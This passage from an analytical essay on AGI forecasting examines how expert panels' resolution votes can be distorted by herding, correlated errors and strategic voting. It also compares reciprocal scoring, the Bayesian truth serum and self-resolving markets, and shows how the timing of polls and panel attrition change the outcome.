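She also has a reputational reason to agree with the others. If she alone says that AGI has arrived and turns out to be wrong, colleagues will remember it, but nobody will blame her in particular for a mistake that everybody made. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

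Keynes also described a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks best match the average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same. If the organisers reward panelists for agreeing with the majority, our economist faces the same problem. The whole panel could vote "moderate" because everybody expects everybody else to, even if most privately think progress has been rapid.

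A secret ballot with no visible running total works well against pressure to conform and concern for reputation. It doesn't undo what panelists learned from one another before voting. It also doesn't help with the beauty contest, in which people vote as they expect others to, because they can do that without seeing any votes. The remedy for that problem is to pay everyone the same regardless of their answers, or to use a payment that rewards honesty even though it depends on others' answers.

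Keeping votes secret limits which totals the institute can publish. If it published a separate total for its 20 panelists from leading AI companies, and all 20 had voted yes, the total would reveal how each of them voted. The institute could promise to publish a group's total only when both answers had at least a few supporters in that group.

### When talking helps and when it hurts

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density and the number of murders there in a year. Participants answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw every answer. Those who saw other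 people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, put them in groups of 40, and had them estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Participants could revise their answers twice. In the decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and the whole group's average became more accurate. In the centralised groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person. These groups moved towards that person's answer, which helped only if it pulled them towards the truth.

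A small example shows how both experiments could be right. Suppose the true number is 100 and three people guess 60, 70 and 110, an average of 80. If they all move halfway to the average, their guesses become 70, 75 and 95, which are closer together but still average 80. If the person who said 110 doesn't move and the others do, the average rises to 85. Becker and colleagues found this kind of pattern, in which people with more accurate answers revised them less. But if the person who said 60 had been the one who didn't move, the average would have fallen to about 77.

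Discussion helps a panel if its most accurate members are also the hardest to sway. That is plausible when people estimate the number of sweets in a jar, since some may have a good counting method. For AGI, the people who never change their minds include company leaders with products to sell and critics with long public records, and nobody can yet check which of them are right. AI experts also follow the same few launches, charts and well-known commentators, so their discussions may resemble the centralised groups more than the decentralised ones.

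Still, experts don't always herd. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, participants had months to debate and a reward for persuading one another, yet their long-range forecasts didn't converge. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the questions that have since been resolved, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so combining people's answers still helped after all that discussion. But the median was no more accurate than extending past trends, and there were only weak signs that it beat a forecast of no change.

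The tournament also suggests that people who try to follow the crowd may misjudge what it thinks. Participants who were most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. In a beauty contest, such people might vote for the answer they already preferred, sincerely believing it was the popular one.

### What a large panel is worth when errors are shared

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the best-known argument for trusting a majority. If each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the judges err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 73% of the time, in a group of 61 about 94%, and in a group of 339 more than 99.9%.

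The theorem also implies that larger panels do worse when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If a misleading definition or demonstration reduces each judge's chance of being right to 40%, the majority on a panel of nine is right only 27% of the time, and the majority on a panel of 61 about 6%. An even larger panel would almost certainly reach the wrong verdict.

Shared errors also make the panel's average less reliable. Let each judge's error have variance *v*, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and let the correlation between any two judges' errors be *c*. A correlation of zero means that one judge's error gives no information about another's, and a correlation of one means that they always err together. The average of *n* judges has the variance

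*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*.

The average of *m* independent judges would have the variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the panel is equivalent:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

The table applies this to the sizes of LEAP's three groups, as Murphy and colleagues report them.

| Correlation between two judges' errors | 60 superforecasters | 339 experts | 1,400 members of the public |
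|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 339 | 1,400 |
| 0.02 | 28 | 44 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the correlation between judges is 0.1, adding 279 people to a panel of 60 is worth about one more independent judge. A panel with correlation *c* can't be worth more than 1/*c* independent judges, which is ten in this case, however large it grows. Reducing the correlation helps much more. Sixty judges with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about 15 independent judges, more than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.1. Organisers should look for panelists who know different things and read different sources before they look for more panelists.

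The table shows how precise an average is, which doesn't translate directly into the chance that the majority is correct. That chance depends on how the judges come to share errors. Suppose all 339 judges copy a single person on one question in ten and judge independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.1, and if each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 96% of the time (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60%).

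Alternatively, some questions may be easy and others misleading, so that the share of judges who answer correctly varies by question, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. The correlation between judges is again 0.1, but the majority is right only about 73% of the time, roughly as often as a majority of nine independent judges. This case seems closer to a vote on AGI, where everybody sees the same benchmark scores and reads the same definition.

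Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors are when they judge AI. LEAP's experts from different fields gave similar forecasts, which could mean that they share mistakes or that they are all roughly right. The institute could estimate the correlation by asking panelists for nowcasts of quantities that will later appear in official figures, then checking whether their errors go in the same direction. That estimate might still be too low for a question as vague as whether AGI exists.

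### Voting for one's own forecast

Panelists who vote in December 2030 may be settling their own forecasts. That would give them a reason to vote for the answer that improves their score instead of the one they believe.

Panelists usually have only a weak incentive to vote insincerely to improve their forecasting scores. Suppose a panelist predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", and 33% of the other 276 voters do so. If she votes "rapid" too, the final share is 33.2% and her squared error is about 105. If she doesn't, the share is 32.9% and her squared error is about 98, roughly 7% lower. The gain is small, but she takes no risk, since nobody can prove that she misreported her opinion about AI.

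In a majority vote of 277 people on whether AGI exists, a single vote changes the outcome only if the other 276 split evenly. The chance of this is about 5% if each of them is as likely to vote yes as no, and about 1 in 6,000 if each has a 40% chance of voting yes. But when the vote is that close, one vote can greatly change a forecaster's score. A forecaster who gave yes an 80% chance would have a Brier score of 0.04 if the panel voted yes and 0.64 if it voted no.

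Many small temptations could add up. Suppose 40% of the panel sincerely thinks progress has been rapid, but a tenth of the voters vote strategically, and nine in ten of these had predicted a share below 40%. Those nine vote against "rapid" and the tenth votes for it, so the result is

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%.

Strategic voting pulls the result towards what the panel predicted, which makes its forecasts look more accurate than they were. The same bias can arise without cynicism when someone who predicted rapid progress five years ago reads the descriptions generously because she would like to have been right.

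The cleanest remedy is to have some people forecast and others vote. The institute could randomly assign half of its 339 experts to each job, which would leave about 170 voters. Halving the number of voters would be a serious loss if their errors were independent, but it hardly matters if the errors have a correlation of 0.1, because 170 voters are then equivalent to 9.5 independent judges and 339 to 9.7.

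The existing panelists have already made their forecasts, so doing this for the votes in 2030 and 2031 would require recruiting new voters. For the scenario vote, the institute could use its plan for replacing the panel even if the original members are still available. Forecasters might object that they had predicted the votes of the panel they knew.

A simpler option is to leave out each panelist's own vote when calculating her score. The panelist who predicted 23% would then be scored against the other 276 votes, so her own vote couldn't affect her score. In a very close vote on AGI, two forecasters might be scored against different outcomes, because removing one person's yes could turn a majority into a tie. This method also can't stop friends from voting to help one another or remove panelists' wish to have been right. Only using voters who aren't forecasters would remove the personal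 stake, and even they may have made public predictions elsewhere.

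## Can forecasters be scored against one another before the outcome is known?

Someone who forecasts AGI for 2060 may have to wait 34 years for her score. At 5% interest, a $100 prize paid then is worth about $19 today, so it gives her little reason to research the question carefully. Intersubjective scoring avoids the wait by comparing her answer with those of other participants, which the organisers can collect within days. But she then earns money for predicting their answers, and she may do best by hiding her own beliefs about AI.

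Suppose a forecaster privately thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 and expects another group of forecasters to say 25%. She may have evidence the others lack, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, or she may interpret the same evidence differently. In either case, an ordinary scoring rule would reward her in 2040 for having said 60%, but the methods below often wouldn't.

### Predicting another team's forecast

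In reciprocal scoring, two groups predict each other's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a version in *Reciprocal Scoring* in which the organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to be careful, she should look for the most accurate answer, because she expects their forecasts to be close to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls this answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

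Forecasters rewarded for matching one another can also settle on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three give the same answer, even zero, none of them gains by being the only one to change it. Economists call this an equilibrium.

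But if Anna always does the work, and the others know that somebody in the group does, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too. The careful answer is then the only equilibrium left. This argument relies on the rule that all answers must match, so it is weaker when people predict a team's median. If eleven members of a team of twelve say zero, the median is zero whatever Anna says, and the other team can safely say zero as well.

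Our forecaster should say 25% if she cares only about the prize. Karger and colleagues assume that people also care about being right. Let *v* be the weight she puts on the truth and *w* the weight of the prize, with a squared penalty for missing either. Her best report is

(*v* × 60% + *w* × 25%)/(*v* + *w*).

The paper's printed formula omits the division by the sum of the weights. If the forecaster cares equally about winning the prize and reporting her own opinion, she says 42.5%. If the prize matters three times as much to her, she says about 34%. A larger prize encourages more effort, but it also moves her forecast further from her own opinion.

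The paper's proof that people report honestly assumes this problem doesn't arise. In its model, each forecaster's only information is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the truth. Her estimate is therefore also her best guess of everyone else's average, so she can't believe the probability is 60% and expect the others to say 25%.

Karger and colleagues do discuss a forecaster with private evidence, and their remedy is to use large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Suppose our forecaster expects the other team to say 60% if it finds the evidence and 25% if it doesn't. Under squared error, her best report is

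0.995 × 60% + 0.005 × 25% = 59.8%.

The forecaster's best report reflects almost all of her evidence if she expects the others to discover it too. But if all 50 rely on the same few sources, the chance that any of them finds it may be only 10%, and her best report falls to 28.5%. Whoever finds it must also convince enough teammates to move the median.

Large teams don't help if a forecaster disagrees only because she interprets public evidence differently. She would expect the other team to stay at 25%, so reciprocal scoring would reward her for reporting 25% too, even if her own interpretation were right. Many disagreements about AGI, including the one over GPT-6 Astra, are of this kind.

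### What happened when the questions came due

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known within four weeks. They recruited people online to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney on 30 June. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, 1,284 participants remained.

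They had randomly divided participants into three groups. In one, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery for the same prizes and knew that accuracy didn't matter. The table shows their errors on a scale that sets the lottery group's average to zero. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

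| Group | People | Median error of best guesses | Mean error of best guesses | Median error of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the median error of people's best guesses, reciprocal scoring did almost exactly as well as ordinary scoring and clearly better than the lottery. Participants also gave values that each quantity had a 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. When the researchers included these answers, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring, and the difference was statistically significant.

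The two scoring methods performed similarly on the main measure, but the estimate is imprecise. Given the paper's standard errors, the true gap between them could be as large as about 0.15, which is most of the 0.19 that ordinary scoring gained over the lottery. The means also suggest a somewhat larger loss, since reciprocal scoring achieved only two-thirds of ordinary scoring's improvement. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people will work for a prize that depends on other people's forecasts. Participants under reciprocal scoring spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 under ordinary scoring and 37 in the lottery.

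The experiment didn't test whether two groups can predict each other and stay accurate. The superforecasters had a prize for matching the real outcomes, so the panel that participants were predicting had a direct reason to be accurate and no reason to guess what anybody else would say. This ruled out an equilibrium where everyone says zero. A panel forecasting AGI by 2040 couldn't have the same incentive without waiting until 2040. The ten questions also came with links to historical data, so few participants can have had important private evidence.

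In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters did predict each other's estimates. In August 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams had two weeks and no contact with each other, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

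Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. But the teams earned money for agreeing, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they were right. Their basic forecasts were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The study had no comparison group, so forecasters under ordinary scoring might have made the same mistakes, but the teams' agreement gave no indication that their forecasts were too low.

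The policy estimates are harder to check. Some fit later research, such as the low ranking for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The forecasters rated a stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. However, the tournament's version was stricter than most American ones. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the difference at about 15% on average, so their answers seem to have mostly reflected their private opinions despite the incentive.

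### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian truth serum, which the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is meant for questions where only the respondent knows whether she is being honest. Each respondent gives her own answer and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. It would suit a vote on whether AGI exists, because it could reward panelists for voting sincerely.

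Let *x*ₖ be the share of people who give answer *k*, and let *y*ₖ be the average of everyone's predictions of that share. (Prelec uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root.) If a respondent gives answer *k* and predicts the shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, her score is

ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + *c* × the sum over all answers *j* of *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ).

The first part scores her own answer, and the second scores her prediction, weighted by *c*. Suppose 30% of a panel says AGI exists, and everyone had predicted 20%. A "yes" answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores below zero. Here, everyone's prediction scores 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7) = −0.03. If *c* is 1, people who said yes score 0.38 in total, and people who said no score −0.16.

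This doesn't mean that everyone should say yes, because people answer before they know which answer will be surprisingly common. The serum relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone initially thinks that either 10% or 30% of the panel believes AGI exists, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who believes it herself then considers 30% three times as likely as 10%, so she expects a share of 25%. Someone who doesn't believe it expects about 19%. If they all predict the shares honestly, the first part of the formula gives these average scores:

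| Private opinion | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| AGI doesn't exist | −0.20 | 0.01 |

Believers and sceptics both expect to score better by being honest, because each group expects other panelists to underestimate its size. The proof assumes that the panel is large, that its members share the same initial expectations, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else. The organisers don't need to know those initial expectations.

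To use the serum on our forecaster, the organisers could ask whether AGI by 2040 is more likely than not. Her honest answer is yes. If she thinks that 20% of the panel will say yes and that the panel's average prediction of that share will be 15%, "yes" scores 0.29 and "no" scores -0.06. She therefore does better by answering honestly even though she expects to be in a small minority, which is an improvement on reciprocal scoring. But if she thinks her evidence is so unusual that only 10% will say yes, "yes" scores -0.41 and "no" scores 0.06. She then does better by lying, because she no longer takes her own opinion as a sign that others share it. An honest "yes" also doesn't reveal her 60% probability or her reasons for it.

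In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues proposed using the same idea to pick the correct answer to a question. Their rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. The minority who know better expect this mistake, so "no" is more common than predicted, and the rule picks it.

In the example with 30% and 20%, the answer under this rule would be that AGI exists, even though 70% of the panel disagrees. That would be right if the 30% had tested the systems and the others hadn't. But if the panel had merely underestimated how many members use a loose definition of AGI, the answer would result from that mistake rather than from better knowledge of AI.

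*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which paying people by their serum scores made them more truthful. Participants said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had invented, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items. These participants knew whether they had seen a name before, but an AGI panelist may honestly report an opinion and still be wrong.

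### Peer prediction, choice matching and proxy scoring

In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, respondents give only their own answers. The organisers use each answer to predict how another respondent will answer, then score that prediction with a proper scoring rule. In the example above, if she says AGI exists, they predict a 25% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will say so too. If she says it doesn't, they lower that chance to about 19%. An honest answer gives her the best expected score because it makes the organisers' prediction match her own. The advantage is tiny here, about 0.01 on a logarithmic score, though the organisers could multiply all the payments. A larger problem is that they must know everyone's initial expectations, which nobody knows for AGI.

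Choice matching, which Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require that knowledge. A respondent chooses an answer and predicts how many people will choose each one. Her score depends partly on how well the other people who chose her answer predicted. She therefore has reason to answer truthfully if she expects the people who share her view to predict best.

This assumes that people who share an opinion have similar expectations of the panel. Our forecaster might not believe that. If she expects people who predict early AGI to overestimate support for their view, as the most worried participants did in the institute's 2022 tournament, she can earn more by giving a sceptical forecast instead.

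Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed proxy scoring in 2017. It applies an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the outcome with an estimate, such as the crowd's pooled forecast. Under squared error, a forecaster expects her best score if she reports the value she expects the proxy to have on average, so she should give her own forecast if she thinks the proxy is right on average. Our forecaster thinks the proxy will be 25%, so she should report 25% even though she considers it much too low.

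Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores, which compare each forecast with a crowd's pooled forecast instead of the outcome, on resolved questions from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. When there were few questions, proxy scores were about as good as ordinary scores for judging forecasters, plausibly because a pooled forecast is less erratic than a single yes-or-no outcome. But those crowds had shown that they could forecast such events, and nobody has a comparable record for AGI.

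### A market that settles itself

A prediction market normally pays people according to what happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design one that pays them according to a later participant's forecast. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
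3. The last forecast replaces the outcome in the scoring formula.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them earns or loses money according to whether they moved the market closer to the last forecast.

Let *m* be the forecast before hers, *q* her own and *r* the last one. Her payment is

*r* × ln(*q*/*m*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the market is at 25% and a forecaster raises it to 60%. She earns 0.27 if the last forecast is also 60% and loses 0.25 if it is 25%. She would have earned nothing by repeating 25%. On average, she does best by reporting the value she expects the last forecast to have.

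Unlike in reciprocal scoring, later participants can see her report. If they know she is a rational forecaster, they can infer that she has evidence for AGI and take it into account. They will also have their own evidence, which might move the market up to 80% or down to 40%. But if she already knew which way it would move, she would have changed her own forecast. She therefore expects people who know everything she knows, and more, to end up at 60% on average, so she should report 60%, which reveals her private evidence without anyone else having to discover it.

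The proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same view of how evidence bears on the question, reason perfectly, and be indifferent to risk. Each possible piece of evidence must lead to a different forecast, so that others can work out what a person knows. No piece of evidence may be almost worthless or almost conclusive. People's evidence must also be independent given the true answer, which isn't the case when two panelists have read the same benchmark report.

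If the forecaster has merely interpreted public evidence differently, the assumption that all forecasters share a starting view fails. Later forecasters may see that she moved the market to 60%, decide that she is an enthusiast, and move it back to 25%. If she expects this, she should leave the market at 25%.

Even when all forecasters start with the same view, one of them may gain by misleading the next. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market is at 50%, and a forecaster's evidence moves her to 49%. Different evidence would have moved her to 99%. The next forecaster knows very little and believes whatever she reports. Under a simple rule that rewards agreement, she scores −0.693 if she honestly reports 49%, and −0.055 if she pretends to have the stronger evidence and reports 99%. She gains by making both forecasts falsely confident because the rule gives higher scores for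 agreement near certainty than for agreement near 50%.

This is why people near the end get a flat fee. Everyone else has a minimum number of forecasters after her, and with enough of them, their independent evidence outweighs a lie. The number needed depends heavily on the quality of that evidence. Suppose each later forecaster has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By the formula in the paper, 45 of them are enough to keep the average last forecast within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right 60% of the time, the formula gives 149, and at 55% it gives 461, which is more than LEAP's 339 experts. Fewer might be enough, but private clues about AGI in 2040 are probably weak.

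Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, argue that forecasters also need to exchange their reasons. Suppose a fact has three equally likely explanations. One expert has ruled out the second, and another has ruled out the third. Each gives the first explanation a 50% chance, although together they could prove it. If an organiser publishes only the two forecasts and asks again, the experts may think they have both ruled out the same explanation and stay at 50%. The group's forecast could end up anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how much the experts think their evidence overlaps.

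*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) proposes a play-money market with a chat, settled by a random draw. If the final price is 60%, contracts have a 60% chance of paying out. A forecaster with experimental evidence could buy a contract at 25 cents, post the experiment, and expect to gain 35 cents if it convinced the other traders and the final price rose to 60%. This gives her a reason to publish the experiment, which the other methods don't. But a persuasive bad argument would earn her just as much. According to the paper, no single trader should be able to distort the final price by trading.

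They cite a laboratory experiment with play-money markets, in which participants had to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. When participants held private clues and could communicate only through prices, the market failed to combine the clues in half the cases. When all the clues were public, the price was right every time. This supports letting forecasters talk, but the clues about genes had an agreed meaning, and most evidence about AGI doesn't.

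### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Forecasters in a self-resolving market can ignore their own evidence. If each expects all later forecasters to repeat 25%, she does best by repeating it too, so this is also an equilibrium, and the market ends at 25% whatever they privately know. Srinivasan and colleagues can't eliminate this equilibrium, but they make it unattractive. Their payment formula rewards people only for changing the forecast in the right direction, so if everyone repeats 25%, everyone paid by the formula except the first forecaster earns nothing.

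Reciprocal scoring has no such protection. If both teams say 25% because that was the median in last year's survey, they match perfectly and earn the maximum reward. Members of a panel predicting its own answers could easily converge on LEAP's published median of 2050 for agreement on AGI. The institute could change the questions slightly so that no published number fitted exactly, though people might still start from the old figure.

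People do find these empty answers in practice. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues reported an online experiment in which participants repeatedly played a peer prediction game. They learned to coordinate on uninformative answers instead of settling on the honest equilibrium. When payment didn't depend on matching others, most were consistently truthful. A payment meant to encourage honesty can therefore make people less honest, though these participants could learn over many rounds, while LEAP's experts would answer a long-range question once or perhaps once a year.

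The superforecasters in the first study by Karger and colleagues prevented this because they had a reason to care about the truth. An organiser could try something similar by mixing long-range questions with ones that will soon resolve, without saying which count towards which prize. That would work only if participants couldn't tell the two kinds apart, but a question about AGI in 2040 is easy to distinguish from one about next month's oil price.

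### From four weeks to several decades

The evidence from questions that later resolved covers short periods. For reciprocal scoring, it comes from a four-week experiment and an earlier study by other researchers, which asked 167 people to predict one another's forecasts of cinema box office takings but had no control group. For proxy scoring, it comes from a geopolitical tournament. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a project description, lists political forecasts among the serum's applications. Srinivasan and colleagues prove results about their market but report no experiment, and they call testing it the most important next step.

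No one has had time to test any of these methods over several decades, because the oldest, the truth serum, dates from 2004. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still argue, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, for using reciprocal scoring on long-range scenarios. They think it could be very valuable even if the gains in information are modest and limited to one to five years ahead.

There is a good argument for trying reciprocal scoring on long-range forecasts. Ordinary scoring works at least as well over four weeks, but hardly anyone will work for a prize that is 34 years away. For a forecast that long, the fairer comparison is with the lottery group, and people under reciprocal scoring clearly did better than that group.

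But the success may not carry over to forecasts of AGI. When questions resolve every month, forecasters learn which colleagues and arguments are reliable, so the other team's forecast tends to stay close to the truth. A panel forecasting AGI gets no such feedback, so its members could keep getting better at predicting one another, and keep scoring higher, while the whole panel's forecasts became less accurate.

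The institute could test how quickly reciprocal scoring deteriorates by randomly assigning people to reciprocal or ordinary scoring on questions that official figures will settle in one, three and ten years. It could then see whether the gap in accuracy between the groups grows with the delay. A third group, with no reward for accuracy, would show whether either kind of scoring still helped on the ten-year questions.

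Titotal's proposal to ask separately for each person's own forecast would be useful here too, whatever the scoring method. If our forecaster wins her prize by saying 25% and AGI arrives in 2038, nobody will know that her own forecast was 60% unless she was asked for it separately.

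## How does the date of the poll change the answer?

Organisers can schedule a resolution poll in three ways. A fixed-date poll takes place once, on a day announced in advance, like LEAP's vote on AI progress in December 2030. Under a first-majority rule, organisers repeat the poll until a majority says yes, and that poll settles the question, as in the yearly votes on Manifold. In a retrospective poll, voters later name the year the event happened.

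These rules can give different answers even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose forecasters have predicted the year AGI will arrive. In 2035, an impressive product launch raises the share of experts who say AGI exists to 52%. The product disappoints, and the share falls to 44%, then rises to 48% in 2040 and 70% in 2045. By 2050, the experts know much more about what the systems of the 2030s could do, and their median answer is that AGI arrived in 2038.

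Suppose 2035 is the first year in which most respondents say AGI exists. In a fixed-date poll in 2040, most say it doesn't exist yet, and in a retrospective poll in 2050, most say it arrived in 2038. A forecaster who predicted 2038 would be right under the retrospective rule but wrong under the first-majority and fixed-date rules.

### What voters learn by waiting

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research dates American recessions in retrospect. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. Waiting a year allowed the committee to use more complete data and see whether the downturn had lasted.

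People judging AGI would similarly benefit from a later poll. In September 2026 they had GPT-6 Astra's test scores, and by 2030 they will also know how much office work companies managed to hand over to it. Respondents to a retrospective poll can also date AGI to a year when most people hadn't yet recognised it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was in effect forecasting the result of such a poll when he predicted that people would look back and date AGI to about the time of Astra's launch.

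Some evidence gets worse with time, though. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best systems score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes them. A voter in 2050 who wants to compare the systems of 2034 and 2038 may find no useful test that both took.

### Words and memories change

Voters in 2050 may also mean something different by "AGI". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He was forecasting changes in language as well as machines, and a poll in 2000 would have measured both.

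People have often stopped saying that a task requires intelligence once a machine could do it, a habit known as the AI effect. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue was already winning games against the world champion, he said he no longer believed that chess required thought. That was a reasonable conclusion, since Deep Blue could do little except play chess. But a forecaster who had used Hofstadter's earlier standard to predict machine intelligence by 1996 would have been judged wrong in a poll that used his later one.

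The AI effect makes people slower to say that AGI has arrived. The term "AGI" can also become looser, for example if companies keep applying it to their latest products, which would make people say it has arrived sooner. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger by 2050, so a late poll adds uncertainty without a clear bias in either direction.

A written definition limits this drift. Under LEAP's definition, voters compare AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so those voting later shouldn't raise the standard just because AI has made people more productive. But many voters in 2050 will never have worked with a tax lawyer of 2025 and will have to imagine how good one was.

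Memory causes a further problem for retrospective polls. In a study published in 1975, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. After the trips, if students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Because of this hindsight bias, voters who know that a line of research led to AGI may see its early systems as more capable than they seemed at the time, and may date AGI too early.

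Organisers can reduce this bias by asking for a nowcast every year and showing later voters the earlier answers. Those answers may anchor them, but they at least record what people thought before they knew the outcome.

### Who is left to vote

LEAP has already had some trouble keeping its voters. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. Completion fell only another 4% in the third survey, with drops ranging from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy specialists.

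Later figures are more encouraging. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in the spring of 2026. At most 399 people completed the first, so at least 66% of them were still taking part about nine months later. Payment probably helps, since experts receive about $167 for each survey they complete, or $2,000 for a full year.

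A vote on AGI may be much further away. If a panel keeps 90% of its members each year, 59% will remain after five years and only 7% after 25. In November 2025 the institute committed to monthly surveys for at least three years. It expects to continue for many years after that, but its December 2030 votes fall outside the period it has promised.

Departures can change the result if people with different opinions leave the panel at different rates. Suppose 135 of 300 panelists (45%) think AGI exists, and no one changes their mind. Over the next few years, a fifth of the believers leave, and two-fifths of the sceptics leave because they have lost interest in surveys about AI. That leaves 108 believers and 99 sceptics, so the panel now votes yes by 52% to 48%.

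The institute can recruit replacements, and plans to for some of its votes. Recruits may bring the panel closer to current expert opinion, but they also make each year's panel a partly new sample, which matters a great deal under a first-majority rule.

### Why the first majority can come too early

Repeating a poll until it gives a particular answer makes that answer more likely. Suppose that 45% of a large population of experts would say AGI exists, and this share never changes. Each year the organisers draw a new sample of 60 people. A majority requires at least 31 yes votes, and the binomial distribution gives an 18% chance of getting them in any one year. The chance that at least one of ten yearly polls shows a majority is

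1 − (1 − 0.182)¹⁰ ≈ 87%.

A fixed-date poll would misrepresent expert opinion about one time in six, while the first-majority rule would almost always do so within a decade. Polling more often makes the first-majority rule less reliable. If the organisers drew a new sample every month, the chance of a majority would be 91% in the first year.

Larger samples make a majority less likely. With 277 people, the number of experts in LEAP's second survey, the chance of a majority is about 5% in one poll and 38% in at least one of ten polls. With 1,000 people, the chance is below 1% even across ten polls.

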